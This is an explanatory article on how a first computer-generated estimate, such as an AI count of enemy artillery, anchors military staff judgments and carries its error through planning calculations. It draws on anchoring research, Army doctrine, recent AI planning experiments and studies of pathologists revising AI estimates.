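# How a first machine estimate spreads through staff work and group discussion

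## Staff estimates, anchoring and how carried-over error is measured

A first machine estimate is a number that a computer system produces before anyone on a planning staff has estimated the same quantity, such as the strength of an enemy force or the time a convoy needs to reach a river. Staff members then read the number, correct it, brief it and use it in calculations. Psychologists have known for half a century that people's estimates tend to shift towards a number they have already seen, an effect called anchoring. If the same thing happens on a staff, an error in the software's number can pass into plans that no longer show where the number came from. Experiments can test how much of the error survives and whether discussion removes it, but few have involved military staffs, so most of the evidence comes from student laboratories, forecasting, medicine and science advice.

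### What a staff does with an estimate

A military staff gathers information for a commander, works out the available courses of action and turns the commander's decision into orders. Its members divide the work by field. In the Department of the Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), a US manual since replaced, an order has separate annexes for intelligence, operations, fires (artillery and other long-range weapons), sustainment, engineering and a dozen other subjects.

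Each staff section keeps a regularly updated assessment of its own field, called a staff estimate or, in the US Army, a "running estimate". *Standing at the Edge of Chaos and Logic* (2022), a practitioner's guide from The Company Leader, describes these estimates as a way to distill confusing information into something a unit can act on. *Staff Processes in LSCO Pt. 2* (Villanueva, Harrell and colleagues, 2024), a Center for Army Lessons Learned paper on large-scale combat operations, cites the official definition, "the continuous assessment of the current situation". Staffs use the estimate to judge whether the operation is going as the commander intended and whether they can support the next one. It covers facts and assumptions, the state of friendly forces, the enemy's capabilities, conclusions and recommendations.

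In the template that Villanueva and colleagues reproduce from a 2022 Army manual, every staff section describes how the enemy's composition and strength affect its own field. A supply officer cannot count enemy guns and will normally take the figure from the intelligence section, which may have taken it from a computer. The artillery section uses the same figure to work out ammunition, and the medical section uses it to work out casualties. A number that enters early therefore affects more of the later estimates than one that enters late.

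Villanueva and colleagues also want staffs to brief differently. They find that too many staffs overwhelm the commander with raw data. If the facts are two, four and three, the staff should brief the total, nine, and keep the separate numbers ready in case someone asks. This is sensible advice for a busy commander, but it makes an error in one of the numbers harder to catch because the commander hears only the total.

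In an invented example, a system that counts artillery in aerial images reports 120 enemy guns when the true number is 200. The initial error is −80 guns, and nobody on the staff knows it. An intelligence officer writes "120, plus perhaps 20 under camouflage". The 120 is now a baseline, a number the staff adjust in later estimates when they could have made a fresh estimate. The carried-over error is whatever part of the −80 remains in a later number.

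### The anchoring effect

The classic demonstration of anchoring comes from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. The subjects said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to reach their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 among subjects who started from 10 and 45 among those who started from 65. The medians differed by 20 percentage points even though the subjects had seen that the number came from a wheel and had no bearing on the United Nations. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to people adjusting from a starting point and stopping too soon.

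The starting point can also be a person's own unfinished arithmetic. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and gave a median answer of 2,250. Another saw the same numbers in ascending order and gave a median answer of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. They suggested that the students multiplied the first few terms and extrapolated, so the larger opening terms led to the larger answer and both groups fell far short. Staff also calculate in stages, so a subtotal on a planning sheet could plausibly anchor the final estimate in the same way.

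Putting a range around an estimate gives less protection than it seems to. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98 percent of the time, but it fell outside them in about 30 percent of cases. They attributed this partly to anchoring, in which people start from a best guess and don't move far enough from it in either direction. An officer who turns an estimate of 120 guns into "110 to 130" appears more cautious, but the range still excludes the true number, 200.

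### Two measures: the anchoring index and the weight

The usual measure of the effect is the anchoring index, which Palombi, Nonino and Borgatti (2024), in *The effect of social network structure on group anchoring bias*, credit to Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995). It needs two groups of people, one that sees a high anchor and one that sees a low anchor:

anchoring index = (median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

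For the wheel of fortune this gives (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or 0.36. According to the blog post *Meub and Proeger (2014), Are Groups Less Behavioral?* (2015), which summarizes an experiment by two economists, an index of 0 means that people give the same answer on average whichever anchor they saw, and an index of 1 means that they repeat the anchor. For the guns, suppose that one set of officers sees a report of 120 and another sees a report of 280, and that their median estimates are 160 and 256. The index is then (256 − 160) ÷ (280 − 120), or 0.6.

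The size of a measured anchoring effect depends heavily on which anchors the experimenter picks. Palombi and colleagues asked a separate sample of students for estimates without an anchor and used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those answers as the low and high anchors, so both were figures some students would have given unprompted. For the sale price of Edvard Munch's painting "The Scream", the unprompted median was $80 million and the anchors were $10 million and $300 million. The researchers also scored each later answer by its percentile among the unprompted ones, which puts a painting's price and a company's profit on one scale. With no anchoring effect, answers would average about 50. Across six questions, students working alone averaged about 28 after low anchors and about 74 after high ones.

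The index describes a whole set of people. For a single revision the more convenient measure is a weight, w, the share of the new estimate that comes from the number in hand:

new estimate = w × number in hand + (1 − w) × own judgment

At w = 0 the officer ignores the number, and at w = 1 the officer copies it. Suppose an officer who would have estimated 220 guns unaided sees an estimate of 120 and writes down 160. Then w is 0.6, since 0.6 × 120 + 0.4 × 220 = 160.

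Errors combine by the same formula. The system's error of −80 guns contributes 0.6 × −80, or −48, which is the carried-over error. The officer's own error of +20 contributes 0.4 × 20, or +8. The new estimate is therefore 40 guns too low, which understates the carried-over error because the officer's error offsets part of the system's.

The two measures agree if everyone gives the anchor the same weight and the two groups would have made the same median estimate unaided. The medians then differ by w times the distance between the anchors, so the index equals w. In practice people vary, and the measures can differ. First machine estimates also pose a difficulty of their own. The number arrives before the officer has formed a judgment, so nobody observes the unaided estimate of 220, and a researcher has to infer it from comparable people who never saw the number. The number may also change which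 evidence the officer looks for, in which case w describes the outcome of the revision but reveals little about the officer's reasoning.

### When leaning on the machine is right

An officer makes a mistake by giving the machine estimate more weight than its accuracy justifies. A weight of 0.6 does not by itself show this, because the estimate usually carries some information and the officer should move towards it.

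How much it earns is a matter of arithmetic, at least in the simplest case. Suppose that neither the system nor the officer leans high or low over many cases, and that their errors are independent. The weight with the smallest expected squared error is then

justified w = (officer's typical error)² ÷ [(officer's typical error)² + (system's typical error)²]

where "typical error" means the standard deviation. If the system is typically off by 40 guns and the officer by 80, the justified weight is 6,400 ÷ 8,000, or 0.8, and an officer who uses 0.6 is leaning on the machine too little. Swap the two typical errors and the justified weight falls to 0.2. The same 0.6 is now three times what the system deserves. Anchoring in the strict sense is that excess of 0.4. The pull up to 0.2 is justified reliance.

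One bad result is not enough to tell which of the two took place. With the better system, the officer who correctly uses 0.8 arrives at 140 guns, 60 short of the truth and much worse than the unaided 220. Using that weight was still right if the system's record was as good as the officer believed, since a weight can only be judged over many cases. A real staff may not have such a record, particularly for new software or unfamiliar terrain.

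Counting the machine's number twice is a separate fault, and each step towards it can look reasonable. Suppose the system and the intelligence officer are equally accurate. The officer gives the system's 120 a weight of 0.5, combines it with an unaided estimate of 220, and reports 170. A planner then sees 170 in the intelligence estimate and 120 on the system's display, assumes the sources are independent, and averages the two figures to get 145. The machine's number now has a weight of 0.75 in the planner's figure, because it already had a weight of 0.5 in the officer's. The planner's averaging increases the shortfall from 30 guns to 55.

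Seeing two sources may well make the planner more confident. Tversky and Kahneman observed that people are very confident in predictions based on inputs that agree, even though inputs often agree because they overlap, and overlapping inputs support less accurate predictions than independent ones of the same quality. In the American doctrine publication *Joint Planning* (2017), the Joint Chiefs of Staff rate data from one source below the same data corroborated by others, and they tell staffs assessing an operation to track where each item came from. They also want staffs to find out the raw data, assumptions and method behind any data that another organisation has already processed. A planner who did this would discover that the 170 and the 120 share a source.

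### What a random anchor can and cannot show

People should give a number from a wheel of fortune no weight, so the whole index of 0.36 measures anchoring bias. A machine estimate deserves some weight, so an index measured on it mixes sound reliance with bias. The 0.36 therefore can't be used to predict that 36 percent of a system's error will survive in an officer's estimate. The officer might rightly give the machine far more weight than people gave the wheel. An officer who distrusted the software might give it less weight and lose accuracy.

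Experiments with plausible anchors fall somewhere in between. Palombi and colleagues asked whether "The Scream" had sold for more or less than $300 million. A student could reasonably have taken the figure as a hint from the question's writer, and this may explain some of the anchoring effect in such experiments. The wheel supports a narrower finding, that a number can move estimates even when it contains no information and when people have money at stake. This gives reason to suspect that people will give an informative number too much weight. To measure the excess, an experimenter has to know how accurate the number's source is, or let the participants see its record, and compare the weight they give the number with the weight that accuracy justifies.

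### What discussion can do to the pull

Officers rarely revise a number entirely alone. Discussion among people who have all seen the anchor dampens anchoring if the group's estimate shifts less towards the anchor than the estimates of individuals who saw the same anchor and worked alone. Discussion leaves anchoring unchanged if the two shifts are equal and amplifies it if the group's shift is larger.

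Suppose the system reports 120 guns, officers who never see the report give a median estimate of 220, and officers who see it and work alone give a median of 160, a shift of 60. Groups who see the report and discuss it could then produce the following results.

| Group's median estimate | Shift from 220 towards 120 | Effect of discussion | Error against the true 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 30 | dampens | −10 |
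| 160 | 60 | leaves intact | −40 |
| 140 | 80 | amplifies | −60 |

Comparing groups who saw the 120 with groups who saw no number would show that the groups were anchored, but not whether discussion had helped. Discussion may also push estimates up or down for reasons unrelated to the anchor. Using both a high and a low anchor removes much of this effect, because a general push in one direction shifts both medians and cancels out in the difference between them. Meub and Proeger gave high and low anchors to groups and to individuals, as did Palombi and colleagues, but the two teams reached different conclusions about groups.

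Accuracy has to be measured separately from anchoring. In the table, less anchoring goes with less error, but only because the unaided estimate of 220 was close to the truth. If the officers' unaided median had been 300, individuals who saw the anchor of 120 might have estimated 210, and groups who discussed it might have settled on 260. Discussion would then have reduced the anchoring but raised the error from 10 guns to 60.

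Tversky and Kahneman's data include a case of this sort. For 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, they asked one group for values that the true figure had only a 10 percent chance of lying beyond. A second group saw the median values and judged the odds against the true figures lying beyond them. Without anchoring, the second group should have given odds of 9 to 1. Their median was 3 to 1, which Tversky and Kahneman attributed to anchoring on the stated value or on even odds. Yet the second group's probabilities were more accurate. Events that the first group put at 10 percent happened 24 percent of the time, a miss of 14 points, while events that the second group put at 34 percent on average happened 26 percent of the time, a miss of 8.

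## How a computed number enters staff documents and later calculations

The count of 120 enemy guns can spread through a headquarters before anyone there has made their own count. US Army staffs plan in seven steps: they receive the mission, analyse it, develop possible courses of action, wargame them, compare them, get the commander's approval for one and write the order. The U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) replaced the planning chapters of the 2014 manual, and Military History Online's *Mastering the Correlation of Forces* cites a 2024 edition. The Army's older *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) describes the individual steps. The Air Command and Staff College teaches much the same sequence, and its *Joint Campaigning JC5520 Syllabus* (2026) dates the current edition of *Joint Planning*, which covers operations involving several services, to July 2025.

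The page for the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* describes joint doctrine as "official advice" and puts the commander's judgment first. A staff under pressure may therefore skip a check that doctrine recommends.

### Intelligence, facts and assumptions

When a mission arrives, each section updates its running estimate and gathers intelligence from higher headquarters and other organisations. If any of this material includes the estimate of 120 guns, the number enters the staff's work. At this stage, the U.S. Army has the staff send subordinate units a first warning order with a general description of the enemy. It also wants staffs to share intelligence products as early as possible and leave subordinate units at least two-thirds of the available time. This lets several headquarters plan at once, but a subordinate unit may be planning against 120 guns before the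 first staff has finished examining the number.

Staffs examine the enemy mainly in the second step, mission analysis. The intelligence section, with help from the other sections, studies the enemy, terrain, weather and civilians in a process called intelligence preparation of the battlefield. The Army calls this "the fundamental assumption that the rest of a plan is based on". The results become the main part of the intelligence officer's running estimate. The Center for Army Lessons Learned wants staffs to display relevant running estimates for the commander, so the figure of 120 may soon be on a screen as well as in a document.

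Whether anyone has to look at the 120 again depends partly on how the staff label it. The Army defines a fact as a statement that is true or that people think is true at the time. An assumption is something the staff accept without proof because they can't continue planning without it. Staffs should keep questioning their assumptions, try to replace them with facts, and prepare alternative plans in case an important one proves false. But an analyst who believes the system's count can enter it as a fact under the Army's definition, and these instructions then don't apply to it. Labelling it an assumption only partly protects against leaving it unchecked, because leaders treat an assumption as a fact as long as it seems likely to be true and they need it for planning.

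The Army also warns about assumptions that contain other assumptions. Its example is a division commander who assumes that a battalion from the United States will be available in 30 days. The commander is also assuming adequate preparation, usable ports and airfields, good weather and limited enemy interference. The estimate of 120 guns likewise depends on assumptions that the images are recent and cover the whole area, that the software can tell a gun from a decoy, and that few guns are under nets. If the staff write down only "120 guns", later readers can't question those assumptions separately.

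The staff can also send someone to look. During mission analysis they identify gaps in what they know, and the commander picks a small number of critical questions, typically ten or fewer, about enemy and friendly forces. The questions about the enemy guide the collection of new intelligence. If the staff already have an early machine estimate of 120 guns, they may not notice a gap that would be obvious without it, which could make a fresh count less likely.

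Staff sections start deriving other numbers at this stage. The Army suggests a three-column drill that lists a fact, what follows from it and what to do about it. In its example, a brigade has 200,000 gallons of fuel, so it can manoeuvre for only another 24 hours. The staff should request 400,000 more gallons and set a line beyond which the brigade will not advance if the fuel is late. If the brigade actually had 120,000 gallons, it would run out in about 14 hours at the same rate of use, but the document would still show 24 hours until someone redid the calculation.

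### Courses of action, wargames and the order

Planners begin the third step by comparing friendly and enemy strength. The Dupuy Institute, which studies past combat, reported in *How Does the U.S. Army Calculate Combat Power?* (2017) that US doctrine had no formal method for this comparison and left it largely to judgment. The Army warned planners not to choose a course of action based solely on force ratios, but gave them a table of minimum historical ratios as a starting point. The institute found no guidance on whether to count troops or weapons.

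Military History Online takes planning ratios from the 2024 manual and illustrates their limits with three infantry battalions attacking one armoured battalion. The attackers' ratio of 3 to 1 meets a common guideline for attacks, but the armoured battalion has much more firepower and protection. Planners can weight each unit to allow for this, but weighting doesn't correct a wrong count. If a planner values each enemy gun at 1.5 friendly guns, the count of 120 becomes 180 when it should be 300, and the error is still 40 percent.

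In a wargame, the staff play a course of action against the enemy's likely responses. Planners use their assessments of strength both to shape courses of action and to test them. If the staff play the enemy with 120 guns, they test the plan against an enemy who is too weak, and its success is not evidence that 120 is right. The U.S. Army recommends rechecking assumptions before making judgments and decisions. That applies here too, but a staff can review every assumption on its list without recounting the guns.

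After the wargame, planners compare the options, often in a matrix of scores, and brief the commander. By then the gun count may have become a risk score. The commander can ask where the score came from, but can't tell from the score alone that it depended on 120 guns. When time is short, there are fewer chances to ask, and the commander can have the staff develop a single course of action and then wargame it mentally.

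The enemy's strength belongs in the written order's opening paragraph on the situation, and the ammunition and transport figures go in annexes. Subordinate staffs read these and should list the assumptions they have inherited and ask for clarification if the order confuses them. They may also find contradictions in the order, but there will be none to find if every figure follows correctly from 120.

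The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), a handbook for divisions, calls a plan or order an "interim product" and says smaller teams should keep planning afterward for different phases and time horizons. Each team can make a new estimate of the guns, but it already has the 120, and people often adjust such a number too little.

### What arithmetic does to the error

Suppose the artillery section allows 40 rounds for each enemy gun. Each truck carries 200 rounds, and four trucks cross a bridge every minute. The friendly force has 150 guns. The table compares the system's count with an officer's revised figure of 160 and the true number.

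| Derived number | From 120 guns | From 160 guns | From the true 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds needed | 4,800 | 6,400 | 8,000 |
| Truckloads | 24 | 32 | 40 |
| Minutes to cross the bridge | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Friendly guns per enemy gun | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.75 |

Multiplying or dividing a number by a fixed amount leaves its percentage error unchanged. The system's count is 40 percent too low, so the figures for rounds, truckloads and crossing time are also 40 percent too low. The force ratio of 1.25 is 67 percent too high because the number of enemy guns is in the denominator.

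If the commander's rule is to attack only with at least as many guns as the enemy, the decision changes at an estimate of 150 enemy guns. The estimate of 120 permits an attack that the true number would rule out. An officer who adds only 20 guns for camouflage removes a quarter of the error and gets 140, a ratio of 1.07, which still wrongly permits the attack. The revised figure of 160 removes half the error and correctly rules out the attack, even though it is still 40 guns too low.

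Adding other quantities can hide the error. If the force also needs 8,000 rounds for other targets, the staff will request 12,800 when they need 16,000. The total is only 20 percent too low, but the force is still 3,200 rounds short. Subtraction can exaggerate the error or reverse a conclusion. If there are 6,000 rounds in stock for the enemy guns, the supply section will report 1,200 to spare when it is 2,000 short.

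A safety margin helps if it is large enough. Adding 25 percent to 4,800 rounds gives 6,000, still 2,000 short of the 8,000 required. The staff would need to add two-thirds to cover the shortfall, but they have no reason to choose such a large margin unless they know how far off the count might be.

Two errors can also cancel. If each enemy gun required 24 rounds instead of 40, the true need would be 200 × 24, or 4,800 rounds, the same number the staff ordered. Consumption would match the forecast and look like good evidence for the gun count, even though the force ratio would still be wrong.

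### Why three estimates can agree and all be wrong

The commander in the example hears from three sections. The artillery section needs 4,800 rounds, the supply section can deliver them in 24 trucks, and the movement planners can get the trucks over the bridge in 6 minutes. The estimates fit together, and because they are in rounds, trucks and minutes, their common source isn't obvious.

All three sections' figures work back to the same number of guns. Dividing 4,800 rounds by 40 rounds per gun gives 120 guns. The 24 trucks carry 4,800 rounds, which again gives 120, and 24 trucks cross the bridge in 6 minutes. This agreement confirms that the three sections did their arithmetic correctly and used compatible planning factors. It provides no further evidence about the number of guns, because all three estimates contain the same error.

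A separate observation could provide such evidence. Suppose the artillery section has radar that locates guns when they fire, and its officers estimate 190 guns from the radar data without using the image count. The gap between 190 and 120 would give the staff a reason to investigate. A radar estimate of about 120 would also be informative, though less so if the two methods tend to miss the same guns, such as those that stay under nets and don't fire.

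The staff also lose this benefit if the radar officers see the estimate of 120 first and discard detections that don't fit it. Their estimate of 130 would then look like confirmation from a second sensor, even though the first estimate had influenced it. To judge the agreement, a planner needs to know which estimates the radar officers had already seen, as well as which equipment they used.

### Why a correction may stop at the source

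Suppose a drone flight finds the missing guns and the intelligence section changes its count from 120 to 200. Somebody may have typed the supply section's 4,800 into an annex, in which case it will stay there until somebody types a new number.

The people responsible for the later figures may not know that the correction concerns them. A movement planner, for example, has 24 trucks on a timetable. The trucks carry ammunition, and the amount depends on the number of enemy guns, but the timetable lists only trucks and times. The planner could read the new gun count and have no reason to think it affects a bridge.

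Caveats are easy to lose for a similar reason. The original report might have read "120 guns visible on Tuesday, with a third of the area under cloud". A planner multiplying by 40 can use only the 120, so the calculation leaves out the date and the cloud cover. Readers of the resulting 4,800 then don't know that clear weather might change it, or that they should look for an update after the next flight.

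Even a planner who knows all this may hesitate to change the plan. The 24 trucks have drivers, fuel and a time on the road, and other units have arranged their own movements around them. Finding 16 more trucks means reopening those arrangements. Subordinate headquarters may also have issued their own orders. The Army usually changes an order by issuing a second, short one, called a fragmentary order, and each recipient then has to work out what else must change. A correction of 80 guns needs action, though it might be sensible to leave the plan alone for a correction of five. The person holding the timetable may not know how large the correction is.

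A partial update can also confuse readers. If the intelligence annex lists 200 guns and the supply annex still lists 4,800 rounds, a reader who divides the rounds by the guns gets 24 rounds per gun. The reader might conclude that the staff chose a lower allowance, when they had only failed to update the number of rounds.

### Recording the source and recalculating

Staffs can prevent some of these failures by recording how they produced each derived number. For the 4,800 rounds, the record would list the count of 120 guns, the system and images that produced it, when the images were taken, the caveat about cloud, and the allowance of 40 rounds per gun. It would also list the figures that depend on the 4,800, such as the number of truckloads.

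Under existing doctrine, the U.S. Army wants staffs to record the reasoning behind a plan so that they can later assess whether the operation is working. Linking the numbers would also make this record useful during planning. If the gun count changed to 200, software could recalculate the rounds as 8,000, the truckloads as 40 and the force ratio as 0.75.

An ordinary spreadsheet does this as long as all the figures are in one file. It's harder once people have copied them into slides, read them out in a briefing or sent them to another headquarters. The record can at least list the people to notify about those copies.

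Automatically changing an order that units are already carrying out would be unwise, because some units might act on the old version and others on the new one. A better system would flag the affected figures and leave the decision to the officer responsible for them. Software also can't redo every judgment. If the staff rejected a course of action because another looked better in a wargame with 120 guns, they need to revisit that choice themselves.

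The links between the figures are useful even before a correction arrives. If the intelligence section gives a range of 120 to 200 guns, the same calculations yield 4,800 to 8,000 rounds and a force ratio from 1.25 down to 0.75. The commander can then see that the decision to attack depends on where in the range the true number lies, which is a good reason to send a reconnaissance flight to check.

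Recalculation fixes only the figures calculated from the count. If the new count is wrong, the software will carry the new error into those figures too. A record of sources would show the commander that the three agreeing estimates all depend on one set of images, but someone would still have to check whether anything was missing from the images.

### AI planning tools in 2025 and 2026

The system in the example produces a single count. Several tools that US forces have been testing enter the process later and produce whole courses of action that contain many numbers.

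One is Thunderforge, a project of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. The contract announcement, as quoted by MeriTalk, describes AI agents that simulate wargames and refine proposed courses of action, work that belongs to the third and fourth steps of the planning process. *Thunderforge AI for American Defense*, from Scale AI, the company leading the work, names the Indo-Pacific and European commands as the first users and promises human oversight throughout. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* reports that the Indo-Pacific command planned to use its work on the project in Pacific Sentry, an exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy.

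The Maritime Executive's *Indo Pacific Command Gets AI Tools for Wargaming and Operational Planning* suggests that the main benefit may be the more ordinary one of collecting and analysing logistics data, which can take staffs hundreds of hours. Much of that work consists of derived numbers like the rounds and truckloads above, so the design of the links between them matters a great deal. The Pentagon is also spending more on such help. In May 2026 it gave Scale AI a $500 million contract to sift data and assist decisions, five times the size of a September 2025 deal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026).

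In the Air Force's DASH experiments, software teams build planning tools and military operators try them. In the second experiment, the tools produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams of people working without them, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The Air Force rated the software about as accurate as people.

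The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts the enthusiasm of the official announcement with the more cautious remarks of a general who discussed the experiment. According to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*, he described subtle errors, such as a failure to choose the right sensor for the weather. He wanted people to keep checking that the plans were viable. He told Breaking Defense (2025) that the developers, who had two weeks to build their tools, had no time to include all the necessary checks. These error rates therefore come from quick prototypes and may be a poor guide to a finished system.

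One tool's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time. The U.S. Air Force found that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent. That would have cut invalid recommendations from 30 percent to under 10 percent, so more than two-thirds of them apparently had one cause. Asking such a tool for more options would not have averaged out the error, since the same fault could affect each new option.

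The number of options also makes checking harder. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is about 300 per problem. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes per problem, or almost 17 hours to check one hour of output. A staff would probably review only a few, and either software or a person sorting quickly would have to choose which ones.

The U.S. Air Force's *Human Machine Teaming in Battle Management* describes the third experiment, in which seven software teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators on courses of action for battle. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that people working without the tools took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 percent of which were viable and tactically valid. The organisers deliberately chose a complex and unfamiliar scenario, so the 48 percent does not describe a staff's ordinary work, but it suggests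 that under such pressure a staff's own plans are an unreliable standard for checking a machine's.

The colonel in charge said that his team observed no hallucinations, the term for content that an AI system makes up. That is good news about one type of error, but a plan can also be wrong because its input was wrong. A tool that receives an incorrect count of 120 guns and plans correctly for 120 hasn't made anything up, and its plan could still pass a review for tactical validity. These experiments graded whole options, so their validity rates don't measure how much error carried over from the first count. Measuring that would require the true number of guns, the machine's first count and the figure that the staff used in each later document.

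## How one person revises a number already on the page

Somebody usually has a chance to correct an error before it passes from one document to the next. An intelligence officer who reads the system's count of 120 guns may know the area or have a newer photograph, and can write down any number that seems right. How far the officer moves from 120 depends partly on why people stay near a number they are given, and psychologists still dispute the reason.

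### Why people stay near a number

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number, adjust it and stop too soon. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of this idea as a loop. People check whether the number is plausible, move it if it isn't, and check again until they reach a plausible one. Since many values are plausible, they stop at the edge of the plausible range nearest to where they started. An officer who would believe anything from 160 to 240 guns would stop near 160 after starting from 120, but near 240 after starting from 280. An expert with a narrower range should end up closer to the middle of it, and an expert in a hurry should stop sooner.

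Röseler and colleagues tested the theory's claim that hurried people adjust less, in four experiments with 898 people and with the hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance. None showed an effect of time. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a figure half or twice the true length. Estimates averaged about 1,570 kilometres longer after the high figures, but a two-minute limit did not significantly widen this gap. The limit halved the time people typically took, but they did not report feeling more hurried, so this was perhaps a mild test. Röseler and colleagues would discard the current version of the theory but still expect some theory of adjustment to succeed.

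A rival explanation is selective recall. Strack and Mussweiler proposed in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* that comparing a quantity with an anchor brings certain information to mind, which people then recall more easily when they make their own estimate. An officer who wonders whether there could be only 120 guns might remember the enemy's recent losses and forget a reserve regiment. Extra time would not necessarily help, because the officer could spend it on the same one-sided evidence. Looking for reasons why 120 is wrong should help more. Röseler and colleagues consider this theory falsified too, citing later experiments.

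People may also treat the number as a hint. If so, its influence should depend on how much they trust the source. An officer who learned that the software had failed on similar terrain should then largely ignore its count. If anchoring came only from early stopping or selective recall, the discredited count could still shift the officer's estimate.

There is good evidence that trust in a number affects how strongly it influences people's estimates. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which pools 2,601 measurements, puts the average gap between high-anchor and low-anchor answers at about 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect. The effect is weaker, or absent, when the anchor is a random number. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people judged from 160 photographs whether someone was over 21. Participants who rated the AI's accuracy 20 percentage points higher gave its advice about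 0.07 more weight, while those who were 20 points more confident in their own judgment gave it about 0.06 less. The explanations can all be partly right, since an officer could take the 120 as a hint and then recall facts that fit it.

### Pathologists revising an AI's estimate

Pathologists often estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. The estimate affects whether a genetic test on the sample will be reliable, and experts frequently disagree about it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who do this work, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage in 20 images. Two weeks later the participants saw the same images again with an AI system's estimate beside each one. In each round, they did half the images against a ten-second countdown. The researchers didn't have to invent the AI's mistakes, because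 it was a working system that did very well on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

Rosbach and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts each final estimate from the participant's own first estimate and the AI's. Over all 560 final estimates, the formula gave a weight of 0.55 to the participant's own figure and 0.44 to the AI's. The weights were 0.57 and 0.41 without the countdown and 0.50 and 0.48 with it, so people under time pressure relied on the AI almost as much as on themselves. If officers behaved like these pathologists, an error of 80 guns in the AI's estimate would leave an error of about 33 guns in an unhurried final estimate and 38 in a hurried one. But counting guns is a different job, and the officers might trust their software more or less than the pathologists did.

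The AI made participants more accurate on average. Their typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But when participants' revisions crossed the 25 percent mark, a threshold for one kind of DNA test, more were harmful than helpful. Participants moved from the correct side to the wrong side, in line with a wrong AI estimate, 38 times, or in about 7 percent of cases, and from the wrong side to the correct side with the AI's help 29 times. The countdown did not change the number of switches to the wrong side, but the average error in those cases was 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without.

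More experienced participants relied less on the AI. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means copying it, people with more than 15 years of experience scored about 0.18 lower than people with less than five, after allowing for confidence. Participants also relied slightly less on the AI when they were more confident in their first, unaided estimate, though this result was borderline. Reliance was higher when they were more confident in their final estimate, but it's unclear which caused which, because people may feel surer when they find that the AI agrees with them. Lower reliance isn't always better because, as Rosbach and colleagues point out, an experienced pathologist may also ignore good advice.

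### When a positive weight is not a bias

Rosbach and colleagues interpret the weight of 0.44 as moderate anchoring, but it may also have been about the right weight. The AI was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate in 297 cases and further away in 234, which suggests the two were about equally accurate. If their errors were also independent, the best weight would be near a half.

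The participants could also tell, to some extent, when the AI's estimate was better than their own. They gave it a weight of 0.74 when it was better and 0.30 when it was worse. Ideally the second weight would have been much lower, but they could not know for certain when the AI's estimate was worse.

The design also cannot separate the AI's influence from the effect of a second look, because participants looked at each image afresh in the second round and nobody did that round without the AI. A fresh look would often have moved people towards the AI's figure even if they had never seen it, since both were estimates of the same true percentage. If the pathologist and the AI were equally accurate and all their errors were independent, including those in the pathologist's two readings, the fitted formula could give the AI a weight of up to about a half even if the AI had no influence. Real pathologists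 probably repeat some of their own errors, which would reduce this effect. A comparison group who read the images twice unaided would show how much of the 0.44 came from seeing the AI's figure.

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects more broadly to this kind of research. He discusses an experiment in which researchers told people that an AI was 85 percent accurate at predicting students' results, although its accuracy in the main task was around 60 percent. People who followed its wrong predictions were acting sensibly on what the researchers had told them. Collins also noticed that whatever reduced how often people followed wrong advice also reduced how often they followed correct advice. He thinks people more commonly err by moving too far from a good algorithm's estimate.

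Research on ordinary advice supports him. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, note that people often discount advice and would make more accurate estimates if they gave it more weight. People may not give a machine's advice more weight than a person's, either. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), forecasters moved on average 41 percent of the way from their own first forecast towards a personal AI's recommendation, and 44 percent of the way towards a human expert's.

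### The order in which numbers arrive

The pathologists made their own estimates before they saw the AI's, but an officer who opens the system's report first does not. This order affects how people use advice. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) compared the two orders in five studies. People who saw the advice first tended to adjust away from it, so fewer of their estimates ended up close to it than when people estimated first. If people simply stuck to the first number they saw, we would expect the opposite.

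The people who judged first were still more accurate, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*. They were less influenced by bad advice and didn't move away from good advice. Both groups did better than people who got no advice. An officer who sees 120 first may therefore change it unnecessarily if it is accurate, or correct it too little if it is wrong. Writing down an estimate before opening the report takes a few minutes and gives the staff the unaided figure they need to measure w.

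A second estimate often arrives and contradicts the first. In *Judgment in the presence of multiple conflicting anchors*, Bixter and Luhmann (2025) showed people both a high and a low anchor. The participants' answers fell between those of people who saw only the high anchor and those of people who saw only the low one, but whichever anchor came first had more influence. This happened with both plausible and implausible anchors. In a third experiment, people did a distracting task after each anchor, and the first anchor's advantage was no longer statistically significant.

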